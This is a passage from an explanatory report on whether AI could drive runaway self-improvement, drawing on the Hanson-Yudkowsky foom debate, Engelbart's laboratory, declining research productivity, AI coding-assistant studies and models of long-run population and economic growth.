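| Explosion | *k* well above 1, with very short rounds | One system improves faster than the rest of the world can respond |

He attributed roughly the middle view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that this was fair. The argument for this view is that the world is already full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries, which has produced roughly exponential growth, and that a single AI system would contribute only a small part of the total.

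Yudkowsky thought the deeper disagreement was about which evidence to trust. Hanson favoured what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting an event from similar past cases instead of from its details. For example, someone predicting when they will finish their Christmas shopping should ask when they finished last year, because people who imagine every step tend to be too optimistic. Hanson's similar cases were earlier changes in the economy's growth rate.

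Yudkowsky argued that every past growth rate came from human brains of about the same speed and design, so there was little reason to expect the old pattern to continue once brains improved. He relied on an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the American central bank tried to use this pattern to reduce unemployment, people came to expect the inflation and the pattern changed. Lucas concluded that economists should model the causes of people's behaviour, because a pattern may not survive a change in those causes.

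Yudkowsky acknowledged a weakness in each argument. People who take the outside view often choose different past cases and reach different answers. He cited one writer who compared the arrival of superhuman AI to prophecies of a new world, which have always failed. Models of hidden causes, meanwhile, are hard to fit to limited data and can easily go wrong. He said his own model supported only a rough prediction that growth would be much faster than Hanson expected, and he did not claim to have enough data for numbers.

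He therefore asked both sides to write down their assumed returns as curves and check them against the past. A theory in which more intelligence brings almost no benefit, for example, should not imply that ten chimpanzees can replace a human researcher. A theory of very large returns has to explain why progress in some sciences seems so slow despite growing investment. This would test both theories, although a curve that fits human history could still be wrong about AI.

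### Later restatements

Hanson's position had changed little by the time of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), which reports that he thought changes in the rate of innovation had been extremely rare. Economic models sometimes contain quantities that could in theory drive each other to explosive growth, but this seldom happens in practice. He still thought that new ways for experts to communicate, such as scientific societies, were the main cause of the Industrial Revolution.

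This account of industry is in some tension with his criticism of Yudkowsky. A scientific society is a way to improve how people find things out, so it fits Yudkowsky's third level quite well. They disagreed about whether the idea of science or the organisation of scientists was decisive, but in both explanations the Industrial Revolution is a case of people improving how they make improvements.

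Hanson also cited Henrich's argument that humans advanced quickly once culture could carry enough knowledge between generations. He thought a large and varied community of AI systems might speed up in a similar way, but that a single system was very unlikely to do so alone. His main reason was that he thought intelligence consists of many different parts, so improving one part helps the whole only a little.

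In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player in the world after a few weeks of playing against itself. Yudkowsky saw this as support for his side, because a fairly simple system had quickly surpassed what people had learned about Go over many centuries. Hanson replied that an advance in board games is weak evidence of how widely a single advance in AI could apply. In 2023 he repeated that foom would require one system to find a method of self-improvement far better than its rivals' methods and useful for a very wide range of tasks.

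Some of their other disagreements have had clearer results. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the predictions in the debate with what happened over roughly the next 15 years and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall. But Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, Lenat's later attempt to build AI by entering facts by hand, which Hanson had thought promising. Yudkowsky was also right to expect AI before computer emulations of human brains.

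Hanson better predicted whether AI systems could share what they learned. Yudkowsky thought their designs would differ too much for most improvements to carry over from one system to another. Hanson expected the designs to become more alike, as happens with most technologies, and they did converge on neural networks, mainly of one type. Developers can now reuse parts of one system in another, and an improvement to the common design helps with language, images and speech. The same review credits Hanson with giving more weight to computing power, whereas Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more.

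These results make AI progress look more like human culture in one respect, since improvements spread between groups. They weaken the case that one system would pull far ahead of the others. But they have little bearing on how fast the whole field could improve itself, because ideas that spread easily can also speed up everyone's next round of research.

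## Did computers make people better at improving computers?

Engineers use computers to design faster computers, and programmers use software to write better software, so the computer is the tool most likely to have made people better at improving it. It is also easier to study than writing or printing, because companies record what they spend on research and engineers measure how much better each new chip is.

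### Engelbart's plan

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, set out to create such a loop. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force, he treated a problem-solver as a system made up of a trained person, tools, a language and methods. Someone from a society without cars or libraries has the same senses and brain as a Californian, but cannot drive through traffic or request a library book. Engelbart thought intelligence rarely limited people, so he proposed redesigning the other parts of the system.

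He expected a change in one part to make changes in the others worthwhile. For example, a machine that let writers copy and rearrange passages would save typing and also let them compose in a new way, by trying several versions and combining the best parts.

Engelbart wanted to start with computer programmers, because his own researchers would have to write a lot of programs. Four to six of them would build tools for the kind of programming their research required, and then use those tools to build better ones. Later, one team would go on improving the researchers' tools while another adapted them for the outside world. He thought the gains would be obvious without careful measurement, and that if they weren't after a year, the group should become more scientific about it.

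By 1969 Doug Engelbart had a laboratory of about 30 people. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) describes its main product, the On-Line System, which let people write, edit, run programs and schedule their work on a screen. The team had also invented the mouse. In December 1968 they demonstrated all this live for 90 minutes to a large audience in San Francisco (Doug Engelbart Institute, *Doug's Great Demo*). According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, the team followed the plan closely, and even the project managers worked with the new tools.

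Several of the laboratory's most experienced members left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, stopped funding the laboratory in 1974, and the institute sold the project to a company called Tymshare in 1977. The mouse and linked documents eventually spread around the world, mostly through other organisations.

### Why the team did not pull ahead

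In 2008 Hanson used this history to question whether foom was plausible. His posts and Yudkowsky's replies are in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are all useful for improving one another. It keeps the best versions to itself and uses them to make better ones, until it can undercut firms in most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

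Engelbart's laboratory was the closest real case Hanson knew. Its members had a new and very general technology, an accurate idea of where it was going, and years of practice with their own tools. Yet they did not become radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed a crucial idea. He thought that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have made little difference, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate in a large community of people who make and use them.

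The laboratory's later history supports him. It ran the information centre for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and Engelbart hoped that people on the network would adopt his system. Few did, and simpler e-mail programs became standard instead of the laboratory's own. Bardini and Friedewald report that Richard Watson, a senior member of staff, admitted in 1973 that his colleagues had often seen users' needs in terms of their own system, and so had failed to meet them. A team that builds tools for its own use gets quick feedback, but only from people like its own members. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Douglas Engelbart Invented the Future* reports that engineers who had watched the 1968 presentation were awed by it but said it had nothing to do with their jobs.

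But the laboratory had other problems, so it is not a clean test of the UberTool idea. In 1972 Engelbart made the whole staff join discussion groups, where people aired a good deal of resentment about how he ran the laboratory. Some members then took up a self-help course, which divided the staff further.

Yudkowsky thought the plan would have disappointed Engelbart in any case, because the tools helped only with the visible part of thinking, such as typing and moving text. Most of the work of coming up with a good argument happens in parts of the brain that people cannot observe, let alone adjust. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing came from struggling with a typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would really be 2%. Compounded over ten rounds, gains of 20% would make a team six times as productive, while gains of 2% would make it only 22% more productive.

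A small team also relies mostly on advances made by others. Engelbart could improve his software, but he had to buy his computers from other companies. If a team produces only 1% of the advances it relies on, making the team 50% more productive increases the total by 0.5%.

Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that most gains in office work were irrelevant, because what matters is how much of a gain goes into making the next tool. He was asking about the right quantity, but his 2% figure was an illustration. Neither had a measurement of how much faster Engelbart's team had become, and Engelbart had not thought one necessary.

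### The Intel test

Yudkowsky's test for feedback is to imagine giving researchers much better or much worse tools. His original example was the chip-maker Intel. How much would its engineers' progress have changed if, in 2008, they had been allowed only computers from 1998, or had been given sealed computers from 2018 that they could use but not learn from?

He guessed that a doubling would take about 19 months with the old computers and about 17 with the new ones, compared with the usual 18, because computing power was not what held the engineers back. He added that he did not work at Intel and was open to correction.

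This guess implies very weak feedback. Computers from ten years in the future would be about 100 times as powerful, yet the engineers would work only 6% faster. Their speed would rise by less than 1% for each doubling of computing power, compared with 100% in his example of engineers who run on their own chips.

Yudkowsky may have been right about newer computers, but he probably underestimated how much older ones would hold engineers back. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and people drew its layout by hand. By 2008 some chips had hundreds of millions, which engineers could arrange and check only with computationally demanding software. Engelbart's 1962 report describes a simpler test of working with a worse tool, in which he tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing took much longer.

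Taking a tool away shows how much people depend on it, but they can depend on it heavily even if a better version would hardly speed them up. So computers may have been essential to keeping chip progress going without making it any faster.

### Research productivity

Four economists have measured how much research it took to keep chip progress going. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb define research productivity as the rate of progress in a field divided by the research effort put in:

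research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. A company that spends $10 million on research when such workers earn $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, even if half the money goes to equipment.

The number of transistors in a given area of a chip grew at a steady rate of roughly 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers grew 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. Transistor density doubled about every two years, or 21 or 22 times over the period, so each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

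For the whole US economy, growth means growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold but this growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 41.

These figures may exaggerate the decline if college graduates have become less able on average as more people go to college. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) allows for this by assuming that the wage of an equally able graduate rose 1% a year faster. This makes every decline one percentage point smaller, as the table shows.

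| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −8.9% or −5.2% |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −6.3% or −3.4% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −5.1% or −2.3% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −2.4% or +2.3% |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −2.5% |

The first figure for each crop counts only research on better seeds, and the second also counts research on protecting crops. The only exception to the general decline is cotton on the broader count. Chicago Booth reports that the number of researchers working on corn and soybeans grew almost 24-fold.

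Medicine has a less regular record. Research effort on new drugs rose ninefold. The number of drugs approved per effective researcher fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then recovered somewhat, to a fifth of its original level in 2014. For particular diseases, Bloom and colleagues measured productivity as years of life saved per scientific paper or clinical trial. By this measure, cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s and less productive after that.

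The pattern also appears outside the United States. Nintil mentions a follow-up in which Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund used the same method and found declines among Chinese and German firms.

### What the measure leaves out

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why progress should be measured in percentages. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip adds only 2,300 if it started with 2,300, but 2.3 billion if it started with 2.3 billion. If progress means the number of transistors added, then 18 times as many researchers were achieving a million times as much, and research productivity rose more than 50,000-fold. Economists use percentages because economies grow by percentages, and because many of their models assume that a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate. The data show that this assumption is wrong, whether or not the result is called a decline in research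 productivity.

Some measures of progress are crude. A count of new drugs gives a minor one the same weight as a major one, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix. Crop yields depend on weather and pests as well as seeds. However, the OECD notes that better measures of progress in American farming also show a slowdown, which a changing climate or more pests cannot easily explain.

Research productivity can also fall for reasons other than ideas becoming harder to find. Drug companies may unknowingly repeat each other's failures, regulators may demand longer trials, and the burden of knowledge, described in an earlier section, may also contribute. The measure reflects the combined effect of all these causes.

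### Better tools and harder problems

Research productivity can fall even when computers help researchers. Suppose 100 researchers keep a field growing at a steady rate. If the remaining problems become three times as hard while new tools double what each researcher can do, the field needs 150 researchers to keep growing at that rate.

| Situation | Progress per researcher | Researchers needed for the same growth |
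| --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 1 | 100 |
| Harder problems, no new tools | 1/3 | 300 |
| Harder problems and new tools | 2/3 | 150 |

Research productivity has fallen by a third, even though the tools saved the field from having to hire another 150 people. An economist who saw only the first and last rows could not tell how much the tools had helped. The problems might have become 1.5 times as hard with no new tools, or 15 times as hard with tools that made everyone ten times as productive.

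In the same way, an 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips means that problems became 18 times as hard if computers did not help the engineers, and 90 times as hard if computers made each engineer five times as productive. In either case, the feedback from better computers was too weak to keep up with the rising difficulty. A fixed number of engineers could have sustained the pace only if each doubling had made them about 14% more productive, on top of any help they already had. Yudkowsky's guess about Intel implies a gain of less than 1% per doubling.

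### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Another claim that progress is declining relies on citations. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less "disruptive" since the mid-20th century. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the older work it drew on, as though it had made that work unnecessary.

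The score runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only a given paper, two cite both it and its sources, and two cite only its sources, its score is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. Across 45 million papers, the average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same.

A group led by Vincent Holst argued in 2024 that this decline came mostly from faulty data. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be recorded as citing them, so the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such entries were much more common for older papers. When Holst and colleagues looked up the original documents, most of them had references that the database had missed. A plotting error left these entries out of the published charts of the scores, but they still affected the averages, and the decline largely disappeared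 without them.

Park and colleagues replied that they still found a decline after excluding or adjusting for these papers. Even a real decline would be hard to interpret, because reference lists have become longer, which makes later authors more likely to cite a paper's sources along with the paper itself. The spending figures in the previous sections do not depend on citations and are much better evidence that progress has become harder.

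### AI assistants

AI assistants come closer than Engelbart's tools did to the part of thinking that Yudkowsky said a computer mouse could not reach, because they can propose a solution as well as type it. With these assistants, researchers can also run something like the Intel test on real people, by giving them an AI assistant for some tasks and withholding it for others.

Early results on coding assistants varied widely. In 2025 Zheyuan Cui and colleagues published three field experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those with access to an assistant that suggested code completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced programmers gained the most.

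METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found the opposite among experts in the same year. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes the study, in which sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

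METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same people, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

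Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The experiment therefore tended to miss the tasks where AI helped most.

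*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, though the data don't include tasks that nobody submitted.

AI companies have reported larger gains among their own staff. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they said its model Claude made them about 50% more productive, compared with 20% a year earlier. They also said they would not otherwise have done about a quarter of the work they did with Claude, and comparing time per task would not count this extra work. But METR's first trial shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed, and Anthropic's staff had more reason than most to be enthusiastic about Claude.

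Good evidence about scientists is scarcer. According to a widely reported 2024 preprint, AI had helped researchers at a company discover 44% more materials, but in 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the preprint's author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data. Also in 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported that scientists who seemed to have started writing with language models went on to post at least a third more papers, which shows faster writing but not necessarily faster discovery.

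All these studies measured tools from 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, so the estimates are out of date. The studies also mostly measured programming, which is only part of AI research. Suppose programming takes up 40% of a researcher's time and an assistant halves it. A project then takes 80% as long, so the researcher finishes 25% more projects. If problems became harder at the rate they did for chips, the added difficulty would cancel that gain in a little over three years. Even an assistant that made programming instantaneous would raise the number of projects by only 67%, because choosing experiments and waiting for their results would take as long as before.

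## Why did cultural upgrades not produce runaway acceleration?

Growth did accelerate over the last ten thousand years. World output took many centuries to double under farming but has recently taken about two decades. The questions are therefore why growth was so slow for most of history and why it stopped speeding up in the twentieth century.

The table shows the growth modes in Hanson's preferred model and how much output grew during each.

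| Growth mode | Became dominant | Time for output to double | Growth in output while it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | About 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | About 480-fold |
| Farming | About 4900 BCE | 909 years | About 190-fold |
| Industry | About 2020 CE | 6.3 years | Still under way |

The date for industry is so late because the change from farming to industry is very gradual in the model. Hanson's simpler model needs an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, to cover 1730 to 1903.

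Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson suggests that a faster mode of growth may become possible only once the economy is large, dense or advanced enough, which would explain the long gaps between jumps. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks, but a handful of past jumps is very little to extrapolate from.

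### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offers a mechanism for continuous acceleration. Inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people use it, and Kremer assumes that everyone has the same chance of coming up with one. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast. Better technology then feeds more people, and the population grows until living standards fall back to where they were.

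The growth rate of the population is then proportional to its size. If *n* is the number of people and *c* is a constant,

d*n*/d*t* = *c* × *n*²

Under ordinary exponential growth, d*n*/d*t* = *c* × *n*, and every doubling takes the same time. Under Kremer's rule, a population of *n* takes 1/(2*cn*) years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before because the population is twice as large. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on their own chips. Here that time is 1/(*cn*) years, at the end of which the population becomes infinite.

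Kremer tested the rule on population estimates going back a million years. The annual growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for each extra billion people. If the rate kept rising this way as the population grew, one billion people would become two billion in about 95 years. The table compares the rule with Kremer's estimates and extends the comparison to about 2022, when there were eight billion people.

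| Population | Years to double under the rule | Years it took, according to the estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 62.5 to 125 million | 1,530 | 500 |
| 125 to 250 million | 760 | 1,270 |
| 250 to 500 million | 380 | 630 |
| 500 million to 1 billion | 190 | 250 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 95 | 110 |
| 2 to 4 billion | 48 | 43 |
| 4 to 8 billion | 24 | 48 |

The rule fits the 19th century and most of the 20th well. It fits the earliest doubling poorly, and the latest doubling took twice as long as predicted.

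Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar formula in 1960 and announced that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. When that day passed, a little over eight billion people were alive.

Kremer's second test used places that had lost contact. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the tiny Flinders Island near Tasmania. If more people have more ideas, the largest region should have advanced fastest. In 1500 the regions ranked as predicted. The Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas came next with 0.36, and Australia had 0.026. Tasmania had the simplest technology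 of the four. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

Kremer calculates that five places would fall into this order by chance only 1 time in 120. But the places differed in ways other than size, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate. The model also predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimated density.

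### How falling birth rates broke the link

World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. Kremer's fuller model explains why the acceleration had to end. Technology improves faster as the population grows, but people can have children only so fast, so technology eventually grows faster than the population and income per person rises. Higher incomes had meant more surviving children in poor societies, but parents in rich societies have fewer children, partly because higher wages, especially for women, mean that parents give up more income when they spend time raising children.

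Education probably mattered too. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, cites the economist Oded Galor's argument that better technology increased the demand for educated workers, so parents raised fewer children and invested more in each. If so, schooling made people more capable but also helped end population growth.

The average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) projects that the world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall slightly. It puts the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from an estimate of about 30% a decade earlier.

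World population may peak sooner. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, describes a paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who expect the peak in 2056. They think women already have too few children to replace the population, though *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* adds that the data are too imprecise to identify the year this began. Yakovenko's curve peaks as early as 2030 and falls below six billion by 2062. Such a fall is hard to believe without a catastrophe, because the curve extrapolates a formula instead of counting births and deaths.

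### How good is the evidence for a long acceleration?

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BCE. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

Garfinkel concludes that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single jump fits the data at least as well. Using only the estimates up to 1700, he could not rule out steady exponential growth. He also doubts that new ideas were the main source of growth before then, because farmers also cleared more land and crops spread to new places. The one-off spread of maize and potatoes from the Americas, for instance, probably supported much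 of the population growth after 1500.

Paul Christiano, who had argued with Yudkowsky about chimpanzees, replied that a model with several separate jumps has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better. He also argued that growth must have sped up at some point before 1700. If the economy grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have made it 13,000 times larger, which is far too much. But he accepted that this argument depends on a doubtful figure for the year 1. If the economy only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about hundredfold growth over the earlier period, which is much more plausible.

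Roodman built a statistical model to test for acceleration while allowing for plagues, wars and luck. In simplified form, it is

growth rate = *s* × (output)^*B* + depreciation + random shocks

If *B* is 0, the underlying growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as in Kremer's rule for population. Using estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman found a *B* of 0.55, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Each doubling then takes about two thirds as long as the last, so output in the model still reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047.

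Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could collapse as well as take off, not as a forecast of infinite output. The model also fits poorly in two important periods. Output grew faster than predicted during the Industrial Revolution, and it has fallen further and further behind the predictions since 1960.

In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether *B* was 1, when any value above 0 produces runaway growth. But Roodman also said that growth may well have accelerated in separate episodes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that such episodes would raise the question of whether another, faster one is possible.

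Later studies by physicists have not settled the matter. Yakovenko found that population growth was roughly exponential until 3000 BCE, accelerated mildly until 1700, and then changed suddenly, following von Foerster's formula until 2000. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) likewise finds that the formula works best for the first 290 years of the Industrial Revolution. Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels, but Garfinkel notes that coal mattered little before the 19th century.

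Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model*, fit one equation to 12,000 years of population growth, with a switch from accelerating to slowing growth around 1970. But they let the equation's main constant change between periods, so the equation describes the changes of pace without explaining them.

All these curves depend on much the same guesses about the distant past. But it is well established that growth became much faster after about 1700 and stopped accelerating in the second half of the twentieth century. If Garfinkel is right that there was a single jump, there is less to explain, because the Industrial Revolution would be an exception to normally steady growth.

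### Slow rounds and small gains

Two possible explanations for the lack of runaway acceleration are easy to confuse. Each round of cultural improvement may have taken a long time, or it may have led to too little further improvement. The table shows the total gains that follow from one initial gain, for two values of the feedback multiplier, *k*.

| Gain per round (*k*) | Length of a round | Total after 100 years | Total after 500 years |
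| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 25 years | 3.4 | Just under 5 |
| 0.8 | 5 years | Just under 5 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 25 years | 7.4 | 225 |
| 1.2 | 5 years | 225 | About 500 million |

When *k* is 0.8, the total never passes 5, however short the rounds are. When *k* is 1.2, longer rounds only delay the growth.

With *k* at 1.2, growth in the table is only exponential. It runs away only if *k* rises or the rounds get shorter. If the first round lasts 25 years and each later round is a tenth shorter than the last, infinitely many rounds fit into 250 years. But if people always need, say, ten years to learn enough to make the next improvement, the rounds stop shrinking and growth settles to a steady rate.

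Long rounds of improvement do not seem to have been the main obstacle to runaway acceleration. In chip-making, each doubling of transistor density took far less than a human generation, yet the doublings did not speed up. Slow teaching also explains little of why Arabic numerals took three centuries to become standard in Europe.

If each round of improvement contributed only a little to the next, progress would come in bursts that fade. Many individual inventions seem to follow this pattern. Mental abacus, for example, improved children's arithmetic but little else. Worldwide growth did not fade, however, so if most inventions led to little further improvement, either a few led to a great deal or population growth compensated.

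### Why growth was slow for so long

Kremer's main explanation is that few people were alive to have ideas. By his figures, the world had about four million people in 10,000 BCE, fewer than many cities have today.

The loss of skills would have made this worse. If it slowed progress a lot, small and isolated groups should have stagnated or declined, while large, connected ones kept improving. Flinders Island fits this pattern, and so does Tasmania if the loss of skills that Henrich built his population model to explain really happened. Kremer thinks such losses mattered in a few places but not much for the world as a whole. When Roodman extended his model back a million years, it gave early humans only about a 2% chance of ever taking off, because decay usually outweighed growth. He suspects that this result is partly due to what the model leaves out, such as the arrival of language.

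Writing and printing made losses rarer, so forgetting is a poor explanation for what happened after 1960.

People may also have had too little reason to improve shared ways of thinking. Someone who invents a better notation or way to teach reading cannot easily charge everyone who benefits. If this held progress back, methods that directly benefit their users should have spread first, and others should have needed support from a church, a state or a patron. The record fits this quite well. Merchants were among the first Europeans to adopt Arabic numerals, Sweden achieved mass reading through a church law, and Engelbart's laboratory depended on the Pentagon. Garfinkel adds that hostility to commerce and disbelief in progress were much more common before the industrial era. But nobody has measured how much weak incentives slowed the improvement of these methods. Governments also spent far more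 on schools and research in the twentieth century than ever before, so weak incentives can hardly explain why acceleration stopped then.

### Why the acceleration stopped

The end of rapid population growth came at the right time to explain why acceleration stopped. If each gain sped up the next by adding people, growth in total output should have stopped accelerating soon after birth rates fell, and Roodman's model does start to overpredict in 1960.

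If harder problems prevented runaway acceleration, a fixed number of researchers should make less and less progress. The fall in research productivity described in the last section is strong evidence that this has been happening since at least the 1930s. Over the very long term, however, Roodman found no clear sign that ideas had become harder to find.

Harder problems alone would not have stopped the acceleration. Kremer considers a case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so the same number of people would produce slower and slower technological growth. If better technology still feeds more people, doubling the population raises the population's growth rate by almost 60%, because the extra inventors more than make up for the harder problems. Once better technology no longer increases the population, nothing in the model offsets the harder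 problems.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* combines the two explanations. When ideas get harder to find, a steadily growing population produces steady growth, and growth accelerates only if higher output also makes the population grow faster. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) concludes that this can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries over the last 150 years.

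This account explains the steady growth less well than the acceleration. Roodman notes that American income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while the country's population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7% a year. The account implies that income growth should have slowed too. A likely reason it did not is that the number of researchers grew much faster than the population, which can offset slower population growth for a long time but not forever.

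The unchanged brain cannot explain the timing either, because it was the same before and after 1960. It may explain why nothing replaced population growth. When population growth slowed, there was no quick way to make each person a much better thinker, and genetic change was far too slow to help. If this explanation is right, acceleration would resume if people could greatly improve the brain itself. No one has ever done so, which leaves the prediction untested.

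The best explanation for the last sixty years is therefore that problems became harder and the population no longer grew in response to better technology.

### More minds or better minds?

Growth can come from having more people or from each person thinking better. In Kremer's simple model, the rate of progress is the number of people multiplied by how productive each person is at research. Doubling either has the same effect, so we cannot tell from world totals which one changed. Literacy, schooling and population all rose together during the Industrial Revolution, and Kremer thinks it plausible that research productivity per person rose then too.

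Comparisons between countries show that a large population alone does not guarantee high research productivity. China and India had huge populations but low research productivity when Kremer wrote, and he suggests that their low incomes were one reason. Belgium was rich because its people and institutions could use technology from elsewhere, not because it had many inventors.

A more general version of the model separates the effect of more people from the effect of better technology, which here includes methods of thinking. Kremer assumed that technology in rich countries grew by 2% a year and their population by 1%, and combined this with the long-run population record. Together, these imply that doubling the population makes technology advance about 2.3 times as fast, while doubling the level of technology with the same population makes it advance only about 1.3 times as fast. To keep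 its percentage growth rate steady, technology would have to advance twice as fast when its level doubled.

The exact figures depend on rough assumptions, but Kremer has a stronger argument that knowledge alone was not enough. The level of technology roughly doubled within a few decades after the Second World War, yet growth did not show the sharp acceleration we would expect if knowledge were sufficient.

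This limits how much culture can have improved people's ability to make further improvements, at least in recent times. However much schooling, notation and computers helped twentieth-century researchers, they did not make up for the growing difficulty of the problems.

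## Which limits on cultural progress apply to AI systems?

AI systems will face harder and harder problems too, but developers can copy them, redesign them and, given enough chips, run more of them.

| Limit on human culture | What differs for AI | What could still slow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every generation has to learn skills again | Developers can copy a trained model at once | What a copy learns on the job disappears unless someone saves it |
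| The brain stayed the same | People or AI systems can redesign the model | Redesigns need testing and often retraining |
| Birth rates fell as incomes rose | The number of AI workers grows with computing power | Chips are scarce, and experiments need them too |
| Problems got harder | More and better workers can attack them | Difficulty may rise faster than ability |
| Experiments take time | AI systems may choose experiments better | Many experiments cannot be hurried |
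| People had to understand and adopt new ideas | AI systems can use each other's results directly | People may insist on checking them |

### Copying, redesigning and adding workers

Most pupils end up worse than their teacher at a hard skill, but a developer can copy a trained model with no loss. In Henrich's model of skills, this sets the copying loss, α, to zero. Even one learner is then enough to keep a skill, which protects AI systems from the kind of loss that Henrich inferred in Tasmania. But identical copies also shrink β, the variation between learners that gave each generation somebody better to copy, so copying doesn't help AI systems find improvements.

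Copying also removes much of the burden of knowledge, because every copy of a model begins with everything the original learned in training. But what a copy works out later normally disappears at the end of a session unless the system writes it down or developers use it to train another model.

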